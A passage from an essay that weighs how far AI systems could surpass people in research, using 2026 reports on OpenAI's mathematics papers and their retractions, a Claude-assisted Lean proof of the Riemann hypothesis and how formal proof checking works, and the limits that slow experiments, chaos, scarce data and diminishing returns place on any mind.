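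If each group of results answers one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The failures would show what the model still can't do, which matters as much as the successes for judging its ability.

Some of the claimed successes were also wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first withdrawals, which followed a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. Only about 42% of the main results came with a proof that a computer could check.

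Mathematicians disagree about how high a quality of thought such results require. Scientific American reports that the key step in an earlier result from Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and attributes the step to superhuman patience rather than a profound leap. Astra's advantage would then be one of speed. But both papers had been available for about seven years without people combining them this way, so a patient machine can find things that people miss even when the ideas needed are already public.

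A more impressive result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that he published the proof only as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. Nobody could read and understand all of it, but two organisations that support Lean certified the proof within a day.

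They could do so because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 works. Checking a proof in Lean similarly requires no insight into prime numbers. Lean's kernel, a small piece of code, checks that each step follows from earlier steps and basic axioms. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

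People still have to check that the code proves the right thing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean can't verify that the claim at the top of a file matches the intended problem. In this case, the checkers could compare the claim with a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, which is much less work than reading the proof.

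A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, but readers of the paper aren't reading the argument that the computer checked.

People can state a mathematical problem and recognise a correct solution, even one far too long for them to have written. Chimpanzees can do neither, so Vinding and Hanson are right that human understanding gives us a position that chimpanzees never had. But people can know that a proof is correct without understanding it. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) quotes no one who claims to understand the whole proof, and the Oxford mathematician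 James Maynard says that nobody yet does.

Mathematicians needed computers to help check proofs before AI was finding them. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked users of the proof assistant Lean to check a complicated new proof. So a proof can be too hard for experts to check confidently by themselves without being the work of a mind far above theirs.

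It is also hard to say how far Claude surpassed people in this case. Alpöge chose the approach, which builds on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and he found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. This is strong evidence that AI can contribute to discoveries that generations of mathematicians had failed to make, but weaker evidence that it could have made them without a mathematician.

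Few other fields have such reliable checks, and even in mathematics, outsiders can check only what a company publishes. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### What better thinking can't do

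The physical world limits what any mind can achieve. How far machines can exceed people therefore depends on how close people already are to those limits, which varies from field to field.

Faster thinking can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, but a better scientist can choose better experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If an AI system chose drugs that succeeded half the time, the same number of trials would produce five times as many useful drugs, although each trial would still take as long. The system could also run more trials at once if enough patients were available. Slow experiments are therefore a better reason to expect a large gap between AI and human ability to open gradually than to expect no large gap.

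The limits on predicting chaotic systems are harder to overcome, because tiny measurement errors grow rapidly. A cleverer forecaster can't do much about this without better measurements. Suppose, for illustration, that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, or grows about a thousandfold in 20 days. Measuring the air a thousand times more accurately would then extend the forecast by only 20 days, and a million times more accurately by 40. Real forecasts face tighter limits because small disturbances grow faster.

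People and machines can often control things they cannot predict. Nobody can say which way a broom balanced on a hand will tip in ten seconds, but people can keep it upright by reacting whenever it starts to fall. A machine that reacts faster can balance a shorter stick, which falls more quickly. Faster reactions help only if the machine can also influence the system strongly enough, so they would help much more with a power grid or a fusion reactor than with a hurricane.

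Scarce data limits thinking in a similar way. If a coin lands heads 55 times in 100 tosses, it might be biased, but a fair coin lands heads at least that often about 18% of the time. No amount of intelligence can settle the question from those tosses alone. Reliably detecting a bias of one percentage point would take at least 10,000 tosses, and many questions in medicine and economics also involve small effects that take a lot of data to detect.

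People haven't learned everything they could from existing data. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while others described blood problems that those effects might relieve in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers and toes go cold and numb. Hardly anyone had read both sets of papers. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later supported the idea. An AI system that had read every medical paper might find many more such connections, though doctors would still have to test them.

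The remaining objection is that returns diminish. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models think longer. In the standard harness, Astra gained 16 points when its reasoning effort was raised from medium to high, but only about 4 and then 3 from the next two increases. Someone who saw only those results might conclude that it was approaching its limit at around 65%.

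With the other harness, the same model scored almost 100%. Returns had diminished for one way of using the model, but a better way was available. The same often happens in human progress, as when steamships replaced sailing ships that were improving only slowly. But a new method can't help when nothing is left to gain, as in tic-tac-toe, and nobody knows which sciences are nearly finished. In 1894, the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the great underlying principles of physics seemed to be firmly established, but physicists discovered radioactivity two years later.
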